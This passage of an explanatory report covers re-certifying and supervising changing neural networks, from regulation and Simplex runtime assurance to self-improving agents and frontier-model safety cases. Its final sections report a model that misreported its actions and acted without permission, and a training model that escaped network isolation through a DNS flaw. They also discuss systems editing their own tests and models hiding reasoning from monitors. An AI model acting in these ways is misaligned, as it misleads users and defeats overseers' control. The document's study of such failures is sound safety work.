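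A predetermined change control plan avoids some of these applications. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- the methods it will use to develop, validate and release them;
- an assessment of how the changes will affect the device.

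The FDA reviews the plan along with the device application. If it authorizes both, the manufacturer can release each planned update without applying again. Suppose the plan for a device that detects tumors allows retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the new version finds at least 95% of the tumors in a test set. The manufacturer can release a version that finds 96% if it also meets the plan's other conditions. The plan does not cover changing the device to detect a different disease as well, so the ordinary rule applies to that change. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios.

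The plan is somewhat like a safe parameter region, since both define a set of future versions in advance. A safe region comes with a proof that every network in it meets the specification, whereas under a plan the manufacturer has to evaluate each new version, mainly by testing it. The manufacturer could also require a proof, for example that every version keeps the drug dose below a fixed limit. It would still need the tests, because Pham and Sun found that a network can keep all its certificates while forgetting most of its task.

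### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which include software that screens job applicants and safety components in some products. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The conformity assessment is the process of showing that the system meets those requirements. According to the Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

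When an update requires a new assessment, the provider carries it out itself for most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including employment and education. Outside bodies have a larger role in biometrics and in products, such as some medical devices, that other EU laws already require them to assess.

Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer whose software ranks job applicants. If the retailer starts using the software to choose employees for promotion and adds video analysis, the change is likely to be substantial unless the original assessment anticipated it. Routine retraining on the latest twelve months of applications is harder to classify because it might slightly change how well the software works for different demographic groups. It is also unclear whether the change is substantial when the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one. A broad original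 assessment would cover more of these updates, so providers have a reason to do more work at the start.

Schnurr points to the Blue Guide, the EU's general guidance on product rules, under which manufacturers who need a new assessment do not have to repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. Incremental verification uses the same idea, but in a product assessment engineers and assessors have to judge which aspects are unaffected.

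Neither article requires a mathematical proof. The Act sets requirements for matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A proof could support a claim about robustness but would not settle most of the others. The law is also broader than network verification. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance. A team that moved a certified network to a different computer could therefore face a legal question as well as the floating-point one.

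In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, has since changed Article 43, but the Commission's online copy still shows the older wording. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* article, the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

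Schnurr's hospital example shows a further gap: the rules cover a change to one system, but the danger comes from how several systems work together. The update to the risk score was part of a declared plan, so on its own it would probably not count as substantial, yet it could make the alarms less reliable. Contracts between the vendors would at least show which of them has to recheck its product.

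### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules on trustworthy AI. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the agency's first detailed proposal to 10 November 2025. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out the task and links it directly to the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

EASA's proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, as Unmanned Airspace reports in *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It applies to supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabeled data. EASA plans to add generative AI later, along with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular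 areas of aviation.

The type of training therefore affects when a developer will have rules to follow. The collision-avoidance networks from the first section learned to reproduce a table of known answers, so their training would fit the first framework. A controller that learned to avoid other aircraft by trial and error in a simulator would not be covered until a later framework, even if a verifier had proved the same specification for it and the networks.

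## Choosing between re-certification and runtime assurance

Engineers can supervise each new version while it runs instead of proving it safe. The best-known way to do this is the Simplex design. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running.

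### How a Simplex design works

A Simplex design has three parts:

- The advanced controller performs well but has no proof. The learned component goes here.
- The baseline controller is simpler and usually performs worse, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe.
- The decision module checks each command from the advanced controller and gives control to the baseline while the baseline can still prevent an accident.

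Timing matters because a car's momentum can make a collision unavoidable before the car touches anything. Engineers therefore calculate the recoverable region, the set of states from which the baseline can still keep the system safe. Every state in this region is safe, and a system that starts there and follows the baseline never leaves. The decision module allows a command only if the system would still be in the region one time step later.

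Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a small rover among fixed obstacles. Its baseline controller brakes as hard as it can, and from speed v the rover stops within

v² / (2 × deceleration)

The rover's top speed is 0.8 meters per second and its deceleration is 1.6 meters per second squared, so its longest braking distance is 0.8² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 meters. It must stop at least 0.2 meters from any obstacle, and the engineers add 0.01 meters for anything that sticks out between two sensor beams. At full speed, the nearest obstacle must therefore be at least 0.41 meters away. At half speed, the braking distance falls to 0.05 meters, so 0.26 meters is enough.

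Suppose the rover heads straight for an obstacle at full speed and the advanced controller never slows it down. The decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, and the rover travels 0.08 meters between checks.

1. At 0.55 meters, the next position would be 0.47 meters away. This is more than 0.41, so the module allows the command.
2. At 0.47 meters, the next position would be 0.39 meters away. The module refuses the command and the baseline brakes.
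3. The rover stops 0.27 meters from the obstacle.

A module that only checked whether the next position was at least 0.21 meters away would have let the rover continue to 0.23 meters. Braking from there would have left a gap of 0.03 meters.

### Why the proof survives every update

The safety proof goes one step at a time. The system starts in the recoverable region. At each step, the decision module checks whether the advanced controller's command will keep the system there. If it won't, the baseline controller takes over and keeps it in the region. The system therefore never leaves the region, which contains no unsafe states.

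This argument does not depend on how the advanced controller chose its command, so the same proof holds however often the controller's weights change.

For example, the small network could be the advanced controller for the following vehicle in the previous section. A suitable baseline matches the speed of the vehicle ahead, which keeps the gap constant, so the recoverable region is every gap of at least 10 meters. With *a* = 1.6, the network violates its contract at a gap of 30 meters by outputting −0.1. The decision module calculates that the gap will shrink to 29.9 meters and allows the output. With *a* = *b* = 3, the network outputs −1.5 at a gap of 10 meters, and the module blocks the output because it would shrink the gap to 8.5 meters. The same proof covers both versions of the network.

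The proof depends on the baseline, the sensors and the model of the vehicle. If wet ground cuts the rover's deceleration from 1.6 to 1.2, its braking distance at full speed rises to about 0.27 meters. If it starts to brake 0.41 meters from an obstacle, it then stops about 0.14 meters away, which is too close. Engineers have to recalculate the region after fitting new brakes, but not after retraining the network.

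### Retraining the network while the baseline drives

In the original design, the baseline keeps control until someone re-enables the advanced controller by hand. This is safe, but the rover may never reach its target. Phan and colleagues' version, the Neural Simplex Architecture, returns control automatically. The rover's advanced controller resumes once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 meters away, which guarantees that the module will not need to intervene again for several steps. A shorter distance would cause more switching but would not make the rover less safe.

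The architecture also retrains the network while the baseline is driving. At each step, the network outputs a command that the rover does not carry out. A simulation predicts the command's effect, and training penalises the network if the rover would have left the recoverable region.

Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points. The baseline had to take over in 456 of these runs, and the network received 70,974 updates. They also tested the network without supervision from 1,000 starting points, before and after the updates. The number of runs in which it left the recoverable region fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Another three million steps of the original training helped less, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the network had handled badly.

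All of this took place among the twelve obstacles the network had trained on, so the figures may not carry over to a new area. The rover also still needs its decision module, because eight failures remain.

Re-certification is hard in this case because the component changes so quickly. The 70,974 updates took about two hours of simulated driving. If a verifier needed one minute for each version, checking them all would take 49 days.

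A second test used an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The baseline turns the insulin pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, and it triggered the baseline in 250 of the first 400 runs. After 61 updates, it did not trigger the baseline in any of the remaining 9,600 runs.

The artificial pancreas also shows how the choice of baseline limits the guarantee. Blood glucose should stay between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre. Turning off the insulin pump early enough can prevent a fall below 4, but it cannot bring down a level above 11. The decision module therefore protects only the lower limit. Training encourages the network to respect the upper limit but does not guarantee that it will.

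Supervision can also hide bad behaviour during training. In a pendulum experiment, Phan and colleagues replaced every unsafe command with the baseline's command and trained the network only on the replacements. The resulting networks left the recoverable region in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalised for their own unsafe commands never left it.

### Checking a plan instead of proving the baseline

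A provably safe baseline can be hard to build. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that engineers can calculate one directly if the system and its limits are linear, but have no direct method otherwise. Their design replaces the proof about the baseline with a check during operation:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
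2. The baseline proposes a plan that starts with this command and then brings the system to safety.
3. The decision module predicts what the whole plan would do. If the system would stay safe forever, the module stores the plan in place of the old one.
4. The system carries out the next command in the stored plan.

At 0.55 meters, the rover's plan might be to keep going for one step and then brake until it stops. It would stop at 0.27 meters, so the module accepts the plan. At 0.47 meters, the same kind of plan would stop the rover at 0.19 meters, so the module rejects it and the rover carries out the rest of the old plan, which is to brake.

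The system always stores a plan that the decision module has already checked, so it stays safe whatever either controller does. If a new check takes too long, the system follows the stored plan. The proof requires only that the first plan is safe and that the decision module never accepts an unsafe one.

This proof would also hold for a module that rejected every plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second property, transparency. The advanced controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe plan available, the baseline always finds one and the module always accepts it. Improving the baseline therefore makes the system more useful without making it safer.

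They tested the design on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. As the baseline, they used neural networks from ACAS Xu, the aircraft system from the first section. ACAS Xu advises one aircraft about one intruder, so using it for larger groups goes beyond what it was designed to do.

| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
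| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The required distance was 1,500 feet. The networks alone were unsafe with three aircraft and with fifteen. With four, they were safe but turned the aircraft much further off course than necessary.

These are impressive results from two unverified controllers, but the decision module made its predictions with the same aircraft model that simulated the flights, and real aircraft would differ from that model. The predictions may also be too slow. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so predicting one minute of flight for fifteen aircraft in turn would take about 16 seconds, while the controllers chose a new action every two seconds. A real system would need faster simulation or several processors, or it would often fall back on old plans.

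Mehmood and colleagues ran a second test with ground robots, this time allowing for sensor noise and disturbances. Predicting every position that seven robots could reach took about 2 milliseconds, which is easily fast enough, but robots have much simpler dynamics than aircraft.

### What runtime assurance needs

Every Simplex design needs a safety boundary that a computer can check in time and a safe fallback for the decision module to switch to, so it doesn't help where no action is safe enough to be the fallback. A rover can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, as the F-16s could do in separate circles. An artificial pancreas controller can stop giving insulin but cannot remove an overdose.

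The switching boundary must be defined using quantities the system can measure. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that some properties depend on future behaviour or on physical conditions that no sensor measures, and that others take too long to check. Tests can help engineers set a threshold, such as how much uncertainty to tolerate before switching, but the threshold remains unproven even if a verified module applies it.

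The rover's decision module relies on distance sensors. If an unverified neural network estimated those distances from camera images instead, an update to the network could void the guarantee. Running two copies of the network would not help much, since copies tend to make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception and recommends combining different kinds of algorithm or sensor, so that they are less likely to fail together.

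Supervised systems can also endanger each other. Suppose two of the rovers are 0.49 meters apart and driving towards each other at full speed. Each module treats the other rover as a fixed obstacle, so it predicts a gap of 0.41 meters after the next step and allows the step. But both rovers move, so the gap falls to 0.33 meters, which is less than the 0.4 meters they need to stop, and they collide. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a Distributed Simplex design for groups like this, in which engineers have to prove that the local checks are enough when the systems interact.

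### How the approaches compare

| | Re-certification | Simplex design | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must trust | The verifier or proof checker, and the specification | The baseline, decision module, sensors and system model | The decision module, sensors, system model and first plan |
| When the cost falls | Before each new version | Mostly during design, with a small check at each step | At every step |
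| Properties covered | Any that people can specify and a verifier can prove | Those that the fallback can protect | Those that a stored plan can protect |
| Lost performance | Delayed or rejected updates, and any accuracy lost to certified training | Time under the baseline | Time under old plans |
| If a new version is bad | The old version stays in use | The baseline takes over | The system follows its stored plan |

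The last row matters most when an improvement is urgent. With re-certification, the team can't deploy a version whose proof times out, even if it is safe. With a Simplex design, the team can deploy it immediately, and the decision module overrides only its unsafe commands. But this also lets the team deploy a bad version, which would keep the vehicle safe but might leave it braking for most of the day, so the team still needs ordinary tests before a release.

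Some properties of a network's output are easy to enforce without a verifier. The small network has to satisfy y ≥ 0, and a line of code that replaces y with max(0, y) guarantees this for every *a* and *b*. This works because 0 is always an acceptable output here. A guarantee of robustness, however, requires a proof about the network. If a classifier changes its label for a slightly altered photograph, a supervisor cannot determine which label is right and has no safer label to use instead.

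The two approaches also spend computing power differently, as a simple throughput model shows. The time to re-certify a version is

properties × seconds per property / (cores × speed-up)

Suppose a network has 10,000 properties, each takes 60 seconds to prove, and the team has 64 cores. A full check takes about 2.6 hours, so the team can check nine versions a day. With the 2.4x mean speed-up that IVAN achieved on image classifiers, a full check takes about 65 minutes, and the team can check 22 versions a day.

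That gain is easy to lose. If the verifier has to split on one more unit in every case for each property, the number of cases doubles and the time rises from 65 minutes to 130. A second extra split raises it to about 260 minutes, well above the original 156, so the speed-up offsets only about 1.3 extra splits. Doubling is a pessimistic assumption, because better bounds may mean that many cases need no further splitting. Still, a slightly larger or less stable network could cancel the whole benefit of reusing old proofs.

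Averages can also understate how long a check takes. If one property takes four hours on one core, the full check takes at least four hours, unless the verifier can split that property across cores. Rejected versions also use up checks, so if half of the versions fail, the team can release at most 11 a day.

The full check takes about 167 core-hours per version, whether the network runs on one vehicle or a million. The computing needed for runtime assurance grows with the fleet but doesn't depend on how often the network changes. If a decision module needs 1 millisecond ten times a second, it uses 1% of a core. A thousand vehicles running for 24 hours would use 240 core-hours, about as much as 1.4 full checks. Runtime assurance would need less computing than re-certification for a small fleet with daily updates, but more for a large fleet with yearly updates. The runtime check also has to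 fit on the vehicle's own computer, which may have little spare capacity.

### Combining proofs with supervision

A shield checks every command and replaces the unsafe ones, which can slow the system down. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) measured the slowdown on networks that steer a simulated particle around obstacles. The five best networks had no collisions in 100 trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. A full shield prevented every collision. It also made each run 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the commands.

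Their solution is to find out in advance where the network is safe. A sampling method divides the input range into regions that look safe or unsafe. Marabou then tries to prove that the regions that look safe are safe, and any region with a counterexample is reclassified as unsafe. During operation, the shield runs only outside the proved regions. It was active 29% to 45% of the time, and runs were 13 to 22 times slower than with no shield. That is roughly half the slowdown of a full shield, but still large. The savings were larger in some robot navigation tests, but Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal proofs there, so those results have only a probabilistic guarantee.

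The proofs took around two hours per network on a cluster with 160 processors, and they hold for one set of weights. After an update, the safe approach is to run the shield everywhere and turn it off region by region as new proofs finish. The new version could then start work at once and get faster over the following hours. A team could start from the old regions, much as IVAN starts from its old cases. Corsi and colleagues did not test this, but it seems a natural way to combine incremental verification with runtime assurance, because a failed proof would leave the system slower but still safe.

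Another combination moves part of the proof itself into operation. Engineers can show that a controller is safe with a barrier function, which gives each state a number. The number is at least 0 wherever the system may start and negative wherever it is unsafe, and the controller must never let it fall from 0 to below. For the rover, one such function is

distance − 0.21 − braking distance

The barrier function is 0 exactly where the rover has to brake. For complicated systems, developers train a second neural network to act as the barrier function. They then have to verify that network, which is slow.

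*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) checks a barrier function at runtime, only near the states that the system could soon reach. In the paper's test, one satellite approaches another. Verifying the barrier function for all states took 50 seconds for the smallest network and 253 seconds for one with twice as many layers, and it timed out after two hours for one with eight layers of 16 units. The runtime check averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step for every network, and the controller acts every 100 milliseconds.

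This check needs only limits on the commands the controller can give, not its weights, so the controller can change without a new proof. With the network that had timed out, the monitor found problems in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Henzinger and colleagues warn that the check slows down near the boundary, where an alert may come too late for the fallback to work. So this method, too, depends on having a fallback and enough time to use it.

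Supervision becomes restrictive if the network improves while its fallback stays the same. REVEL, which Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, describe, updates both. It pairs a neural network with a shield made of a few linear rules, and repeats three steps:

1. Start a network that imitates the current shield.
2. Train the network to perform better. The shield stays fixed, so this needs no new proof.
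3. Build a new shield that imitates the improved network as closely as possible, and prove that the new shield is safe.

REVEL never verifies the network. At the time, the best verifiers could not verify any of the networks in these tests within half an hour, whereas linear rules are much easier to verify. To build each new shield, REVEL proves that small ranges of the shield's parameters are safe and keeps training inside them.

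Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control problems, and it clearly outperformed a fixed shield on four of them. In a cruise-control problem, the car with the fixed shield slowed earliest. The car with REVEL closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing, while two ordinary training methods caused crashes. REVEL's guarantee relies on worst-case models that the researchers wrote by hand for each problem.

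Building and verifying the new shields took an average of 87% of REVEL's time on eight of the ten problems. Anderson and colleagues suggest incremental verification to reduce this. A team that wants its fallback to improve therefore has to re-certify something, but it can be much simpler than the network.

### When to use each

Re-certification is the better choice when the guarantee is about the network's answers and no safe substitute exists, as with robustness. It also suits networks that change rarely and are small enough to verify quickly, and devices with no time or power for extra checks at runtime. A team might also prefer it if switching to a fallback is disruptive or dangerous, such as stopping a car on a motorway.

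Runtime assurance is better for physical systems that have a simple safe action, reliable sensors and a good model, especially if the network is too large to verify or keeps learning while in use. The team must be able to tolerate interruptions. It should also track how often the fallback takes over, because a rising rate may be the first sign that an update has made the network worse.

If the fallback protects only some of the properties that matter, a team needs both runtime assurance and re-certification. For an insulin controller, the team could rely on the pump switch to prevent dangerously low glucose and re-certify each new version for the upper glucose limit, which the switch cannot enforce.

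## Judging whether re-certification can keep pace with rapidly improving AI

People decide when to retrain the networks discussed in earlier sections, but an AI system that rewrites itself could produce new versions faster than people can review them. One proposal is to run each new version only after a person or program has proved it safe. The best-known design of this kind requires proof of a property that is harder to prove than safety.

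### Proving that a rewrite is useful

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with two parts. One acts in the world, using any ordinary learning method. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is. Utility is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

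u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each step, T is the last step, and E is the average over the ways the environment might respond. When the proof searcher finds a proof, the machine runs the replacement, which may also replace the searcher.

If the program is left as it is, it keeps searching for better rewrites, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for one. A small speedup therefore does not qualify if it would block a larger one later.

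Such a proof needs axioms about the hardware, the initial program, the rewards, the time each computation takes and how the environment may behave. Re-certification needs much less. In the small network, a verifier can prove y ≥ 0 after *a* rises to 1.2 using only the weights and the range of x. Proving that raising *a* is useful would also require information about which inputs will arrive, the reward for each output and whether a better update might turn up later.

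A useful rewrite can also be unsafe. If the reward ignores some kind of harm, a Gödel machine could correctly prove that a harmful rewrite is useful and then adopt it.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine would miss some good rewrites. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also miss every rewrite whose proof it could not find in time. He argues that this is no cause for worry, because people cannot do much either when no proof exists. But engineers constantly try out unproven improvements and adopt the ones that work.

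### Replacing the proof with a test

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. A new testing tool might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on the language model inside. Their system therefore makes the change and measures the result. It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model's weights never change, but the agent can rewrite the program around it:

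1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Over 80 rounds, performance rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Keeping the weaker agents helped, because some of them led to better ones later.

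None of the four steps checks whether an agent is safe. Zhang and colleagues relied on human oversight and on sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running untrusted code.

Later systems leave less of the process fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a procedure written by people to turn test logs into instructions for the next change, but the agents in *Hyperagents* (2026) can also edit that procedure. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. So a version of that agent might exist for only part of one job.

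### Errors over a long series of versions

A test on a sample of tasks will sometimes pass a change that does nothing or does harm. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing a change that is no better than the current version. If the errors are independent, the chance of passing at least one such change is 64% after 20 of them and 99.4% after 100.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, keep the total risk down by dividing a fixed error budget δ among all the attempts. The allowance for attempt k can be

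α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

With δ = 5%, the first attempt is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The first n allowances add up to δ·n/(n + 1), which never reaches δ. The chance of ever accepting a change that is no improvement is at most the sum of the allowances, so it stays below 5% however long the system runs. This holds even if the errors are not independent. Rejected candidates also use up their allowances, because otherwise the system could keep testing candidates until one passed by chance.

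Stricter tests need more evidence. For one simple test, Wu and colleagues show that a system will accept a real improvement μ with probability at least 1 − β if the number of comparisons between the old and new versions is more than

(2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²

For an improvement of one percentage point and a 90% chance of accepting it, this gives about 236,000 comparisons at the first attempt, 503,000 at the hundredth and 994,000 at the millionth. Protecting a very long series of versions therefore takes only about four times as many comparisons per attempt, even at the millionth. The size of the improvement has a larger effect, because halving μ also quadruples the number of comparisons.

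Wu and colleagues tried the approach on a real image classifier, but made only two attempts. They compared each candidate with its predecessor on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The first candidate was right on 3,941 images that its predecessor got wrong, and wrong on 954 that its predecessor got right, so it became the new version. The second had looked 0.43 percentage points better during development, but in the comparison it was right on 401 images that its predecessor got wrong and wrong on 405 that its predecessor got right, so the system rejected it. Each comparison took about 32 seconds, while the training took about four hours.

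The error budget looks less useful in longer simulations. In one, a quick screening test accepted at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The error budget accepted none, but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations and raised the final score only from 75.8% to 77.7%. An ordinary 5% test at each attempt did just as well with fewer evaluations. In other simulations, the budget prevented more errors than the ordinary test, but almost all of them were acceptances of changes that had no effect. The budget also rejected more real improvements, so the system ended up with lower scores.

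A system that is supposed to keep improving will eventually stop if every attempt needs fresh evidence and the strength of that evidence has a fixed limit, because the expected number of accepted changes is then finite. Collecting more evidence for later attempts can avoid this. Resetting the budget would too, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee.

### What a better score leaves out

A statistical certificate of this kind establishes that the average score went up, but rare disasters can still happen. Even direct tests for disasters have limited power. Wu and colleagues note that zero errors in 2,000 runs are consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.19%, or about 1,900 errors in a million uses.

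The guarantee also assumes that the evaluation stays the same. An accepted change can alter the system's operating conditions, so old test tasks no longer represent its work. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) presents a system designed to allow for such shifts. Its statistical components are well established, but the paper does not prove that combining them is safe when the system being tested also chooses which changes to propose.

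Wu and colleagues require the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget to stay outside the part the system can edit. This restricts self-improvement, whereas a Gödel machine could replace even its proof searcher. The restriction seems sensible, because a system that could edit its own test could pass it without improving.

### Frontier models are too large to verify

The aircraft networks that still appear in the 2026 verification contest have 13,000 parameters each. TopoVerus, the proof-writing model described earlier, has 32 billion, about 2.5 million times as many, and it is small compared with the most capable models. The contest allowed an average of about two minutes for each aircraft problem. If proving one property of an aircraft network took two minutes, and the time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, proving one property of TopoVerus would take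 about nine years on the same hardware. That estimate is low, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of unstable units.

Language models also use a different architecture, the transformer, which contains operations other than ReLUs. The repair method mentioned earlier for vision transformers covers only chosen images, which is far from a guarantee about everything a language model might write.

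Certified training could make large models easier to verify, but a developer competing to release the most capable model is unlikely to accept a loss of accuracy like the one it causes on small photographs.

### Nobody can write the specification

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

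A verifier would need both requirements stated as conditions on the model's outputs. The honesty requirement might be that every report the model writes matches the actions it took. Someone would then have to define when any given English sentence matches any given sequence of actions. The permission requirement depends on what the user meant to allow, which the user may never have put into words.

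Never printing a particular password is an easily defined property of text, and a simple filter can enforce it on any model, just as max(0, y) keeps the small network's output from going negative. The properties that would most need a proof about the model tend to be ones nobody can define.

People also have to think of a failure before they can rule it out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures and later restored limited access. A specification written before the trial would probably have had the same gaps as the tests.

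### A new version can lose the old one's safeguards

Most methods for reusing proofs stop helping when the weights change a lot, as IVAN's stress test showed. A developer who starts from a new base model has no corresponding weights to compare.

Developers train safeguards into language models, such as refusing dangerous requests. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning quickly erodes many of these safeguards, even when the person doing it has no bad intentions. Researchers have proposed defences, but more sophisticated attackers have overcome them. Showing that one version of a model refuses dangerous requests is therefore only weak evidence that the next version will.

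OpenAI had strong reasons to preserve good behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra, but according to Jain, the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on alignment tests. These tests measure how well a model does what people want. OpenAI caught the decline by retesting the new model. A rule that accepted any version with better scores on useful work might have accepted this one.

### Versions that run before anyone releases them

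thezvi points out that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A proof for each release would have to be finished in about that time. Proofs would have to be much faster if the rule required one for every version before it runs, because a model runs many times during its own training.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, training adjusts its weights according to the results, and each adjustment produces a new version that immediately attempts more tasks. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, to get around its network isolation. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, states that the model gained limited internet access and that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A proof required only at release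 would have come too late to prevent the breach.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027 and outpace progress in monitoring and understanding it, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

Still, developers have more control over speed than over the other obstacles. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that earlier in the summer, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A company can choose to wait a month for a proof, but waiting does not help if nobody knows what the proof should establish.

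### Verifying what the AI writes

AI is also making proofs easier to produce, as the seL4 experiment suggested. This helps most with conventional programs, whose parts people can describe. A large network still has exponentially many cases to check, though AI might find better ways to simplify the problem.

A proof about a program is valid no matter who wrote the program. Suppose a company wants to stop agents in a sandbox from reaching the internet. It could specify that messages may go only to addresses on an approved list, ask an unverified AI to write the filter and a proof that it meets this specification, and have a small trusted kernel check the proof. The AI could then improve every day without affecting the guarantee, because the filter would stay the same.

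In the September incident, the model got out through a fault in conventional network configuration, which is far easier to verify than the model itself. But a proof would have helped only if its description of the network included DNS. If the engineers had left DNS out, the proof could have passed while the gap remained open.

Regression verification could also be applied to the Darwin Gödel Machine, since each of its versions changes only ordinary code around a fixed model. It could in principle show that an edit gives the agent no new permissions, but not what the model would do with a new tool that stayed within the old permissions.

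*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes combining a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model of the world, as with the rover on wet ground. A defender of the plan can answer that the model can cover a range of conditions. If the engineers allow for any deceleration from 1.2 to 1.6 meters per second squared, the rover has to stay about 0.48 meters from obstacles at full speed instead of 0.41, but the proof also covers wet ground.

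This answer works for brakes because engineers can measure them and bound their behavior. It is much less convincing for an AI that gives advice to millions of people. A model of users' reactions that allowed for every possibility would make nearly any answer potentially harmful, so the verifier could prove very little, while a narrower model might leave out the reaction that causes the harm. Supporters could restrict AI to tasks for which good models exist, such as controlling a machine. That would be valuable but would not cover the general-purpose systems companies are now building.

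### What OpenAI does for each version

When developers release a new model, they often publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. In 2026 OpenAI began to demand evidence earlier, during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

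Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines this kind of assurance case for frontier AI. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the guidelines recommend:

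- Developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks, and should check the training data for such flaws.
- They should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits beyond which a run cannot proceed.
- Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because training might then teach it to hide its intentions from monitors.
- Versions saved during training should attack the sandbox, so that engineers can find and close the gaps.
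- A live monitor should alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

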